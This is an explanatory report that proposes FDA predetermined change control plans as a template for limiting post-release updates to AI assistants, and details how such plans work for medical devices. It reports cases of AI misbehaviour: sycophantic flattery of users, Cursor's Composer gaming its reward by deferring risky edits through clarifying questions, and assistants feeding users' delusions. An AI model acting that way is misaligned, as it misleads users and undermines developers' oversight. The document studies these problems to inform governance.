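# FDA predetermined change control plans as a template for governing AI updates

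## What problem would limits on AI updates address?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a document that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes together with a medical device. It lists changes the maker expects to make later and explains how the maker will test each one before release. Changes that fit the plan can ship without a new review, which other changes generally need. The idea grew out of medical software built on machine learning, which makers may want to retrain many times after the first sale.

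AI assistants such as ChatGPT also keep changing after release, and outsiders rarely examine the changes before they are released. The policy group The Future Society reviewed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025, and concluded in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that most updates do not receive a comprehensive assessment. The group also classed 61.1% of the updates as possible sources of greater systemic risk, but a new feature or a launch on a new platform counts toward that figure even if it harms no one.

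A company that keeps adjusting an assistant in response to usage figures may unintentionally make it something people use more but benefit from less, even if the updates add no dangerous capabilities. A plan modeled on a PCCP might limit such changes in advance.

### How an assistant changes after release

An assistant is built around a language model, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numerical settings (its weights) that training adjusts. The company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It usually also adds filters, search and other tools, and often a memory of the user's earlier conversations. Some products also have a router, which picks one of several models to answer each message. The company can change any of these without changing the product's name, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the public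 log of changes to the models in ChatGPT, lists dated examples of most of these changes.

New weights come from further training. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI trained one of ChatGPT's models, GPT-5 Instant, to recognize signs of emotional distress more accurately.

The behavior rewarded in training can also change. Developers have long paid raters to compare pairs of answers and trained the model toward the preferred ones, and some now also use the reactions of live users. The software company Cursor does this with its coding assistant, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result. The loop can deliver a new version as often as every five hours.

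Editing the system prompt requires no training. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. Memory changes the assistant for one person at a time, so two people on the same version can get different answers to the same question, and one person's assistant can shift over a year without any update. Routing changes which model a person is talking to. For part of 2025, OpenAI's router sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. After the October training, it began sending many of those conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead.

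Drift is gradual change in a deployed system's behavior or performance, whether from updates, learning, memory or a shift in what people use the system for. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two forms in models served over the internet. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same while the provider changes how it delivers the model. In product drift, the provider replaces the model or redirects requests to another one. In both cases, an auditor sees the same name, and nothing in the response shows the change.

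Ordinary users get even less information. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven of them also ran a consumer chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using. Eight of the nine kept a public changelog, but the changelogs covered launches and prices more reliably than changes in behavior. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months across ten documented releases. These findings cover only disclosure, so they cannot show how often behavior changed without notice.

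An AI model's behavior can change substantially while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a second model played a user sliding into conspiracy or delusion. The researchers ran fourteen conversations of twenty turns each and graded how far the assistant fed the delusion and how far it pushed back or suggested help. They compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5, accessed through the developer API, with results collected in August for an earlier benchmark under the same model name. In August, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior roughly tenfold. By October the ratio had flipped. GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, which makes a difference in procedure a less likely explanation. The change was for the better, and OpenAI could point the name at newer versions. Still, anyone relying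 on the August result in October would have been badly wrong, with no notice that it was out of date.

A single user also has trouble telling when a model has been updated. One odd answer is weak evidence of an update, because the same version can answer differently from one try to the next. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023 and found large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same study also found that a single version could give different answers when asked again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

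Sometimes the company cannot describe the change in detail either. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it reported that users tended to prefer the new version. It said it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

### Engagement and user welfare

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by time spent, messages sent, return visits and approval clicks such as a thumbs-up. User welfare is how well a person's life goes and how well their considered interests are served, which is distinct from how much they use or like the product. The two often go together, as when people return to an assistant because it fixes their spreadsheets.

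Suppose, though, that someone plans to leave a steady job and put all their savings into a café, and asks an assistant whether this is a good idea, hoping to hear yes. One version of the assistant praises their courage and offers to help choose a name. The person gives it a thumbs-up, sends several more messages and returns the next morning. Another version asks how many months of rent the savings would cover, and points out that the forecast assumes a full house every weekday. It gets only a curt "thanks." If the forecast is as bad as it looks, the second answer served the person better, even though the first produced higher usage figures.

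The first answer is an instance of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary training encourages it. Raters who pick the better of two answers on the spot tend to reward whatever feels supportive in the moment, and the model learns to treat comfort and endorsement as the same thing. Retention targets and usage-based pricing also encourage sycophancy. Training seldom accounts for users' regret or progress toward a goal, because these show up weeks later, if the company learns of them at all. Anderson and colleagues contrast this with a mentor, whom people trust partly because the mentor will tell them that an idea is bad. Memory may make sycophancy worse for some users. OpenAI has seen cases of this, though it has no evidence of a broad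 effect.

On the other side, Jackson and colleagues reasonably argue that live users with work to do are hard to fool, so each attempt by the model to game its reward soon shows up as something like a bug report. That seems right for code, where a bad edit often fails within the hour. Anderson and colleagues themselves grant that preference training works well when people can judge success immediately, but the café owner may need a year to judge it.

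A company typically judges an update with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a group still using the old one. Suppose 3 in every 100 conversations resemble the café case, and an update makes the assistant a little more encouraging only in those. Approval and return visits rise slightly, and no figure on the dashboard falls. The harm falls on a few people, outside the product and after the test has ended. An employee who wants to block the update has only a hunch, while the test results favor releasing it. Something like this has happened at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, although its A/B tests had looked favorable.

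The time horizons involved are short. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a program at Meta to predict whether a user would return within six hours of a session, as a way of choosing which versions of an assistant to include in seven-day A/B tests. They note that a six-hour return does not distinguish a user who came back because the assistant was useful from one who came back because it was not. They refuse to treat the prediction as a measure of welfare or as grounds for a launch.

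Small gains in engagement also accumulate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the models behind Meta's social chat characters. Meta optimized the models directly for engagement and released eight of the versions to the public. Seven of those eight raised engagement over the baseline in week-long tests, the best by 19.4% on a measure of depth. These characters exist largely for entertainment and company, so heavier use may be closer to what their users came for, and the gains are not evidence that users were better or worse off.

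Companies can also reverse a helpful change because it lowers usage. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT's router after it reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a hard question. That explanation rests on one unnamed source, and the cost of running those models was another factor. Companies also don't always favor changes that increase usage. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe", which look designed to keep a conversation going.

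### Reviewing a product that will not hold still

The FDA reviews medical devices before they go on sale, including software meant to diagnose or treat disease. The maker files a marketing submission, and the agency reviews the version submitted. This works well for a locked algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input, but poorly for one that keeps learning. In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA acknowledged that its traditional approach was not designed for such products. Under its existing guidance, retraining on new data would often require another review, so a maker could either leave its product unchanged as better data accumulated or file repeatedly. The paper proposed that the maker instead state in advance its performance goals and its method of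 making changes, and continue to monitor the device in use.

To apply this idea to a general-purpose assistant, the company and an outside reviewer would agree before release on an assistant plan that limits how much later versions may change. Some of its terms would be behavioral limits, such as a ceiling on how often, in a fixed set of test conversations, the assistant endorses schemes like the café. Within the plan's limits, the company could retrain the model, rewrite the prompt or change the router whenever it liked. An update that broke a limit, or that the plan did not cover, would have to wait for re-review, meaning a new outside examination.

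Others have proposed two similar schemes, neither of which deals specifically with engagement. The Future Society wants full risk assessments for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and light assessment or none for minor ones. Abraham and Bucknall would require re-evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation after smaller drift, and a logged disclosure whenever a company changes a prompt, filter or router.

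Medical device makers have a reason to want a PCCP, because it spares them repeat reviews that the law would otherwise require. Developers of general-purpose AI assistants lack this incentive, because US law requires no equivalent of a marketing submission for their products. A plan would at first only add to their burden.

### Preventing, detecting and answering for a bad change

A rule about updates might prevent a bad change from reaching users, help detect one that already has, or make someone accountable for it. A rule can do one of these without doing the others.

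Preventing a bad update requires a test that runs before release and measures the behavior that gets worse. Cursor tests every new version of Composer for significant regressions before deploying it. Even so, Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because its reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring, after its pre-release tests had apparently missed it, and changed the reward.

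Similarly, in June 2025, OpenAI's monitors detected a rise in content flags, which led the company to withdraw a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. But monitors detect only the kinds of changes they were set up to measure. If an update made a model slightly more likely to agree with bad plans, that would probably not raise any content flags, and outside researchers could detect the change only if they had happened to run the right test before the update.

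Holding someone accountable for a change requires a written commitment, a record of what each version did, and a body with the power to act. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also reduced the time at a third setting, Extended, by mistake. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4 and explained the error in its log. It cited no standard in the log that subscribers could have held it to during the 25 days before the fix.

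The records are also poor. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they examined lets an outsider confirm that the system it serves is the one its safety report describes. A company could in principle pass a test with one version and serve another. The problem is worse when harm is slow to appear. By the time the café fails, the assistant may have been updated a dozen times, and nobody may be able to establish which version produced the advice to go ahead.

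## How does an FDA predetermined change control plan work?

A company that sells a medical device in the United States cannot change it freely, and its obligations depend on how the device reached the market. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but do not need premarket approval.

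After a 510(k) clearance, the maker must file a new marketing submission before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or any major change in what it is for. The rule is stricter after premarket approval, when most changes that affect safety or effectiveness need a supplement. The maker can make smaller changes on its own if it documents them. A PCCP covers only changes large enough to need a submission. In a January 2025 webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff stressed that PCCPs are optional and added that makers may keep filing separately for each change.

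### Where the plans came from

Drug manufacturers had a similar arrangement first, called a comparability protocol. In it, a company describes a future manufacturing change, such as a move to new equipment, and the tests that will show the drug is still the same. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company can later make the change with a lighter filing than it would otherwise need.

The FDA wrote in 2019 that it had already tried reviewing planned changes to devices in several De Novo decisions on gene-sequencing tests. Its discussion paper that year proposed doing the same for machine learning software. The FDA warned in the paper that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the proposal fully, but it authorized the first plans for AI devices around 2020 without them.

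In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, codified at 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, covers devices with or without software. Under it, a manufacturer does not need to file a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot bring a weak product to market on the promise of fixing it later.

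The FDA gives the practical details in its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it published as a draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few differences between the two, apart from the final version's wider scope, which covers all AI rather than only machine learning. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, and its page for that version describes the same three-part plan. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list the same main contents as in the 2024 text, including a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

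Regulators in other countries have also taken up the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, known as N90. Its first principle is that a plan should be "focused and bounded", with changes specific enough to assess and within the product's original purpose. The forum also wants plans to follow the maker's existing risk management, rest on evidence gathered throughout the product's life, and keep users informed before and after each change. The fifth principle is to manage the plan throughout the product's life, not just prepare it for the first sale. N90 has no legal force, and some countries may not accept such plans.

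### The three parts of a plan

A plan opens with the Description of Modifications, which lists each change the maker intends, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device must reach. For example, a maker might plan to retrain a model that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes until it detects a higher percentage of them, specified in the plan.

The Modification Protocol then describes how the maker will carry out and test each change. The FDA recommends that it cover data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures for every change on the list. Several changes can share a method, and a table can show which methods apply to each.

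The maker explains where new data will come from and how it will keep the test cases away from the people developing the model, because a model tested on cases it has already seen will look better than it is. The test cases should represent the patients the device is meant for, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. Developers also learn something about a test set each time they see a result, so after several rounds of reuse they may end up with a model that performs better on the test than on patients. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. It also asks how makers will establish the right answer for each case, which it calls the reference standard. For instance, several radiologists might read each image and settle their disagreements by an agreed procedure.

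The retraining part identifies which pieces of the software may change and what will prompt the maker to retrain, such as a certain amount of new data, a shift in the data the device receives, or a set date.

The maker chooses the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for performance evaluation before the new version exists. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device and the most recent version. It also asks how the maker will make sure that a gain on one measure does not come with an unacceptable loss on another, as when a model detects more disease but raises many more false alarms. The IMDRF adds that acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful.

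Finally, the update procedures cover how a new version will reach devices already in use, what the maker will tell users, and how it will monitor the results.

Under the protocol, the maker produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keeps it in its own files. The FDA agrees to the test in advance, but the maker runs it, reads the result and decides whether the new version has passed. This saves time but makes the arrangement depend heavily on how well the maker and the FDA wrote the test.

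In the last part, the Impact Assessment, the maker takes each change on its own and compares the changed device with the unchanged one. It discusses the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, and explains how the tests will control the risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose the maker of an app that examines skin lesions plans to support cheaper phone cameras and, separately, to speed up the analysis. Either change might slightly reduce accuracy on blurred images, and the owner of a cheap phone would be affected by both.

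The maker writes this assessment before making any of the changes, so the cumulative part is largely a forecast. The IMDRF asks for it only "where possible", but also asks makers to monitor the cumulative changes as they make them and confirm that the evidence still supports the product's intended use. The FDA recommends that the protocol include tests of the planned changes in combination, where applicable.

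### Why a plan holds only a few changes

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to test. Before authorizing a plan, the FDA has to conclude that the device will remain safe and effective after each listed change, even though nobody has made those changes yet. It can reasonably conclude this about a proposal to retrain on more data from the same kind of patient until the model reaches a stated sensitivity, but it could hardly do so for a proposal to improve the model as better techniques appear. Review time also matters because, according to the IMDRF, some regulators must finish a review by a fixed deadline whether or not the submission includes a plan.

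The changes the FDA considers suitable mostly concern performance or inputs. A maker might retrain a model on new data of the same type, make its software work with scanners from another manufacturer, or add a patient's age to the information the model receives. Some changes in use may also qualify, such as tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves, once the maker has enough data on that subgroup.

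Every change must keep the device within its original intended use. The FDA is almost as strict about changes to the indications for use, which state in more detail which patients and conditions the device is for. It thinks it would struggle to assess most of these changes in advance. One of its hypothetical examples is software that helps primary care doctors assess skin lesions, with a plan to extend it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum standard. Under this plan, the maker can add two new smartphones but not a heat-sensing camera, which the plan does not cover. It also cannot release a version for patients to use at home, even though the software would analyze lesions much as before, because home use would bring new risks that the plan does not reduce.

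The FDA's 2019 paper discussed bolder changes, such as turning software that aids diagnosis into software that gives a definitive diagnosis, but the later guidance is more cautious. If the FDA and the maker cannot resolve a plan's problems, the maker can withdraw the plan and the FDA may still authorize the device.

### Deciding whether a change needs review

Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the maker works out for itself whether each change fits. The FDA sets out the procedure in a flowchart, which comes down to four steps:

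1. Check whether the Description of Modifications lists the change.
2. If it does, check whether the maker carried out the change exactly as the Modification Protocol prescribes and met the acceptance criteria.
3. If both answers are yes, document the change and the analysis behind it, and release it without a new submission.
4. If either answer is no, assess the change under the ordinary rules for device modifications. If they require a new submission, wait for authorization before releasing the change.

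A change not listed in the plan may be minor, in which case the maker only has to document it. A listed change that departs from the protocol will probably need a submission to the FDA, because a plan should include only changes that would otherwise need one.

The FDA illustrates this with software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker has a plan to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition. It collects the new data and retrains as intended, but it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Although the retrained model may well be an improvement, the maker needs a new submission because the FDA never agreed to that way of judging it.

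In a new submission, the maker can ask the FDA to authorize the modified device, a revised plan, or both. FDA staff explained in their webinar that a plan applies only to the version of the device it came with. If the maker makes a significant change outside the plan, it must therefore establish the plan again for the new version.

### A patient monitor, inside and outside the plan

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software for intensive care. Its AI model analyzes signals from a bedside monitor, such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, to detect patterns that occur when a patient starts to become unstable. When it detects one, the software sounds an alarm. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

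A model that sounds fewer alarms may also miss more emergencies, so the plan has two acceptance criteria. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and the model's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must not fall below the original device's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The original device serves as a frozen baseline, a fixed version against which the maker compares every later one.

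The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original device detects 95% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points, so sensitivity may not fall below 93%. The retrained model detects 378 of 400 test episodes, or 94.5%. Chance can easily move a result based on 400 episodes by a point or two, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 92.3%. The maker cannot rule out that the true figure is below 93%, so the model fails. If it had detected 945 of 1,000 episodes, also 94.5%, the interval would have stopped at about 93.1% and the model would have passed. This example treats the original 95% as exact, but a real test would usually have to allow for uncertainty in that figure too. Because the number of test cases can decide the outcome, the FDA asks makers to explain how they will choose that number.

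In the FDA's first scenario, the maker follows the protocol, false alarms fall significantly, and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the label, informs users, documents the change and releases it without a new submission.

In the second scenario, the maker retrains the model to try to raise its sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the maker notices that the new model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not. The maker wants to advertise this ability. The plan does not list such a change, and the protocol has no method for testing predictions about the future, so the maker needs a new submission.

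In the second scenario, the maker needs re-review because it wants to make a claim the FDA has never examined, even though nothing about the device got worse. The new version would apparently also have failed the plan's own test, because the false alarm rate had not fallen.

### Failed tests and deviations

The FDA recommends that makers commit in the protocol to recording the failure and not releasing the change if a new version misses an acceptance criterion and they cannot resolve the failure. The one exception is that a maker may run the test again if it investigates and finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. A corrupted data file would presumably qualify.

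The maker conducts that investigation itself, and the recommended commitment does not include reporting the failure to the FDA. A company eager to release an update therefore has some room to explain away a bad result, although an inspector could find the explanation in the company's records.

Releasing the failed version anyway would be a deviation, the FDA's term for cases in which a maker does not or cannot follow its plan. Although the FDA's guidance is only advice, and a maker may propose another approach that meets the law, deviating from an authorized plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", even if the device works well. Federal law prohibits selling such a device across state lines, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop the sales.

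A maker does not deviate from its plan by skipping a planned change or by filing a new submission for a change the plan already allows. If a maker thinks a departure from the plan is too small to matter, the FDA strongly encourages the maker to discuss it with agency reviewers.

### Monitoring belongs inside the plan

Under a PCCP, the maker tests the changes covered by the plan before release and monitors them afterwards, because monitoring is one of the plan's update procedures. Changes outside the plan generally need re-review before release, and a promise to monitor them closely does not replace that review.

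The FDA suggests that makers explain how they will track adverse events for each update and how they would notice a decline that affects only some groups of patients. It also asks whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. Under section 515C, the FDA can require a plan to include notification if the device does not work as intended.

### Automatic and local changes

The maker must state in the plan whether a person or the software will implement each change. The FDA calls a change manual if it involves human action, review or decision, and automatic if the software implements it, as in continuous learning. The agency is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers limit how far the software may change and discuss their proposals with the agency early. When the 2024 guidance came out, the trade publication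 Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were still locked.

The maker also states whether a change will be global, meaning the same on every device, or a local adaptation, which differs between sites or users, for example because one hospital treats an unusual mix of patients. The maker should explain which local conditions justify the difference. In the FDA's ventilator example, the maker could install the retrained model only at the hospitals where it was suitable. An AI assistant's memory of its user works much like a local adaptation that happens automatically.

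Local adaptations are harder to control because they put more versions in use. Test results from one hospital may be of little use for judging the version at another, and a later global update may interact badly with changes already made to a hospital's version. The IMDRF suggests that makers describe how they will deploy, verify and monitor local versions independently, and carefully consider how local and global changes will affect each other. It warns that some countries may not allow changes for a single institution or patient.

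### Labels and version numbers

The label should tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, so that they know an update may change how it performs or how they should use it. The FDA recommends that the maker update the label after a change to describe the device's current performance, the data supporting the change and how the maker will inform users. The label should leave out planned changes that the maker has not yet made. Describing such a change as complete could make the device misbranded.

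The FDA also wants a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, although makers can withhold trade secrets.

The plan has its own title and version number, and the FDA cites both in the letter authorizing the device. A maker generally needs a new submission to revise the plan, since weakening one of its tests could do as much harm as changing the device directly. The IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor revisions without a new authorization.

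If the maker later files a submission for some other change, it should summarize the changes it has already made under the plan. The FDA uses the summary to understand the current device, but does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate.

### Which version later devices are compared with

A device with a plan may have changed several times by the time a competitor wants to use it as a predicate. Under section 515C(c), the competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under the plan.

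Suppose the intensive care software detected 95% of episodes when the FDA cleared it, and later updates within the plan have lowered this to 93.5%. A rival seeking clearance must still compare its product with the 95% version. If the rival could use the 93.5% version, its product might gain clearance with a slightly lower figure and then serve as the predicate for a worse one, so small losses would build up from one device to the next. The rival would also have to use the 95% version if the updates had raised the figure to 97%.

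However, the comparison version can change. If the maker files a new 510(k) for the updated device and the FDA clears it, the FDA will accept that version as a predicate. The agency compares the updated device with the previously cleared version, so it should notice a large decline in performance. But a decline small enough to pass becomes part of the new standard for comparison.

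## What does the record in medical devices show?

The FDA has authorized several dozen AI devices with a change control plan, a small but growing share of all AI devices. The exact number is uncertain because the agency doesn't routinely publish it. The *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, from the FDA center that regulates devices, gives a total of more than 1,300 authorized AI devices but no figure for plans. Researchers have counted the plans themselves, mostly from the public summaries that accompany FDA decisions, and their counts differ.

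### How many AI devices have a plan

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the FDA had authorized only 53 devices of all kinds with plans, and that 15 of these were AI devices. The agency's list of AI devices had 1,016 entries at the time. The figure of 53 comes from a list kept by Brendan O'Leary, a consultant who once ran the FDA's digital health center. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* put O'Leary's list at roughly three dozen devices in August 2024. Carvalho does not explain how the 53 devices were matched against the AI list.

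The figure of 15 is probably too low. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports 28 plans in 2024 alone, based on a manual reading of the summaries for all 168 AI devices authorized that year. *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that Marta Villarraga of the consulting firm Exponent found 13 plans for 2024 and two for 2020.

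*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent survey. Its search of FDA databases found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, has published figures for later periods in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) and *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). It used AI to identify the 2025 devices and warned that some numbers might be slightly off. Its monthly figures for that year stop in November.

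| Who counted | Period of authorization | AI devices with a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | All years to end of 2024 | 15 of 1,016 | 1.5% |
| Villarraga, in Eglovitch | 2024 | 13 of about 170 | 8% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 28 of 168 | 16.7% |
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 43 of 794 | 5.4% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 30 of 295 | 10.2% |
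| Innolitics | April–June 2026 | 12 of 86 | 14.0% |

These figures cannot all be right. The higher count for 2024 and the Innolitics count for 2025 add up to 58, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Part of the gap may come from counting documents that mention a plan rather than newly authorized plans. Innolitics noticed one such case. The 2026 summary for HeartFocus, which guides users taking heart ultrasounds, refers to a plan the FDA had already cleared in an earlier submission.

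In every count, at least five in six AI devices have no predetermined change control plan. The share with a plan seems to be rising, but the evidence for this comes from comparing counts that used different methods and from a single quarter of 2026, in which a few more or fewer devices would change the result.

### Why so few makers use one

Dabek and colleagues concluded that there must be unidentified barriers, since makers with little experience seemed as able to get plans authorized as makers with a lot. One likely barrier is the work of preparing a plan. Cassie Scherer of Medtronic, a large device maker with three approved plans, is enthusiastic about them but told the conference Eglovitch covered that they take significant time and effort to prepare. Carvalho worries that this burden will mostly keep out small companies, and notes that no peer-reviewed study has compared it with the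 burden of filing repeatedly.

A maker also has to know what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an analysis of European plans to adopt the mechanism, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes at submission.

Some makers have less reason to negotiate a plan a year ahead because they can get a new model cleared in about a month. The FDA offers a shorter filing, the Special 510(k), for certain changes a company makes to its own device. In the second quarter of 2026, the agency cleared twelve AI devices this way, with a median wait of 29 days. According to Innolitics, Lunit used the filing to change the model and outputs of its mammography software, for example, and Imeka used it to extend its brain-scan analysis to adolescents.

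The incentive could weaken further in radiology, which accounted for 15 of the 28 plans found for 2024. FDA's news page *CDRH New* (2026) lists a September 2026 notice on exempting some radiology software from premarket notification (the 510(k) process), including programs that detect disease or flag urgent scans. A plan would save makers no filings if they no longer had to file for changes.

### What the plans allow

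The public summaries describe plans that are narrow in purpose but allow surprisingly broad engineering changes. Clarius OB AI measures a fetus on ultrasound images to estimate its age, weight and growth. According to Carvalho, the plan for this software lets Clarius replace the model's architecture, change how it trains the model, rewrite the code that processes the model's output, and make the software work with updated versions of its own scanner. For the first three changes, the company will compare the original and modified models on technical measures and in clinical testing. It names overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new patients) and unintended bias as the main risks.

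SleepStageML, from Beacon Biosignals, uses electrical recordings of the brain to label each stretch of the night with a sleep stage. Its plan lets the company retrain the model on new data or with a different architecture. The company can also change how the software cleans the signal before the model runs and how it converts the model's output into sleep stages. Each change has its own acceptance criteria.

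Together, these two plans permit changes to nearly every component of the software. The FDA can accept this because the task stays the same and experts can check the answers. If a new model measures a fetus as accurately as the old one, how the model works inside matters much less.

The last change that Beacon's plan allows is to the thresholds for deciding whether a recording is good enough to analyze. A stricter threshold would reject more of the difficult recordings, and accuracy on the rest would probably rise even if the model had not improved. The plan guards against this only if its tests also count the rejected recordings.

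### One update made under a plan

Published accounts of a maker using its plan are rare. The most detailed one is about Fibresolve, software from IMVARIA that examines chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version and its change control plan in 2024. The second version adds a new type of model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version instead.

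*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly rules out).

Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or three more patients detected, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.7 points. The new version therefore passed comfortably, although neither gain was statistically significant. Among patients whose lung capacity was still well preserved, each version detected only 11.8% of cases.

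This is how a plan should work. The maker set the margin beforehand, compared the update with the authorized version, and published the result, including the unfavorable findings. But the test was fairly easy to pass. For a device that detects 41% of cases, a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now finds. As a second safeguard, the plan also required the new version to meet the original study's targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity.

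A more basic limitation is the age of the data. The 300 patients came from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018, and the first version had been validated on the same patients. Reusing them avoids collecting new data and isolates the effect of the update, and the new model was trained on other people. But the comparison can't show whether either version has become less accurate on the patients and scanners of 2026. The paper also lists IMVARIA among its affiliations, so the company is reporting on its own update.

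### What the public can see

Most public summaries mention the main parts of the plan. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the 43 plans they found. According to Eglovitch, 90% of the plans reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol for making them, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment, and 72% reported all four. These figures measure only whether an element is present, which is a weak test because a summary can mention a protocol without giving the pass mark.

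Among plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on the label or the instructions for use. Only 33% would show a notice in the software, and 30% would contact users directly. A radiologist who doesn't reread the manual could easily miss an update.

Outsiders have more trouble finding out what happened next. A maker keeps the test results for each update in its own files, as the previous section explained, and the summaries were written before any update. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* lists among its limitations that it could not assess changes made after authorization or any drift in performance. Many summaries also lack the baseline figures that an independent researcher measuring a device today would need for comparison. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, only 49 gave both sensitivity and specificity, and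 only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests.

### No study shows that plans make devices safer

Companies can write predetermined change control plans, the FDA can authorize them, and at least one company has tested a substantial update under one. But no published study appears to link having a plan to better patient outcomes, fewer recalls or fewer adverse events, and it is not known whether the plans catch harmful drift.

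Such a study would be hard to do at present, partly because researchers know so little about how AI devices affect patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. A search of the medical literature and the trial registrations linked from FDA summaries found tests on patient outcomes for three of them.

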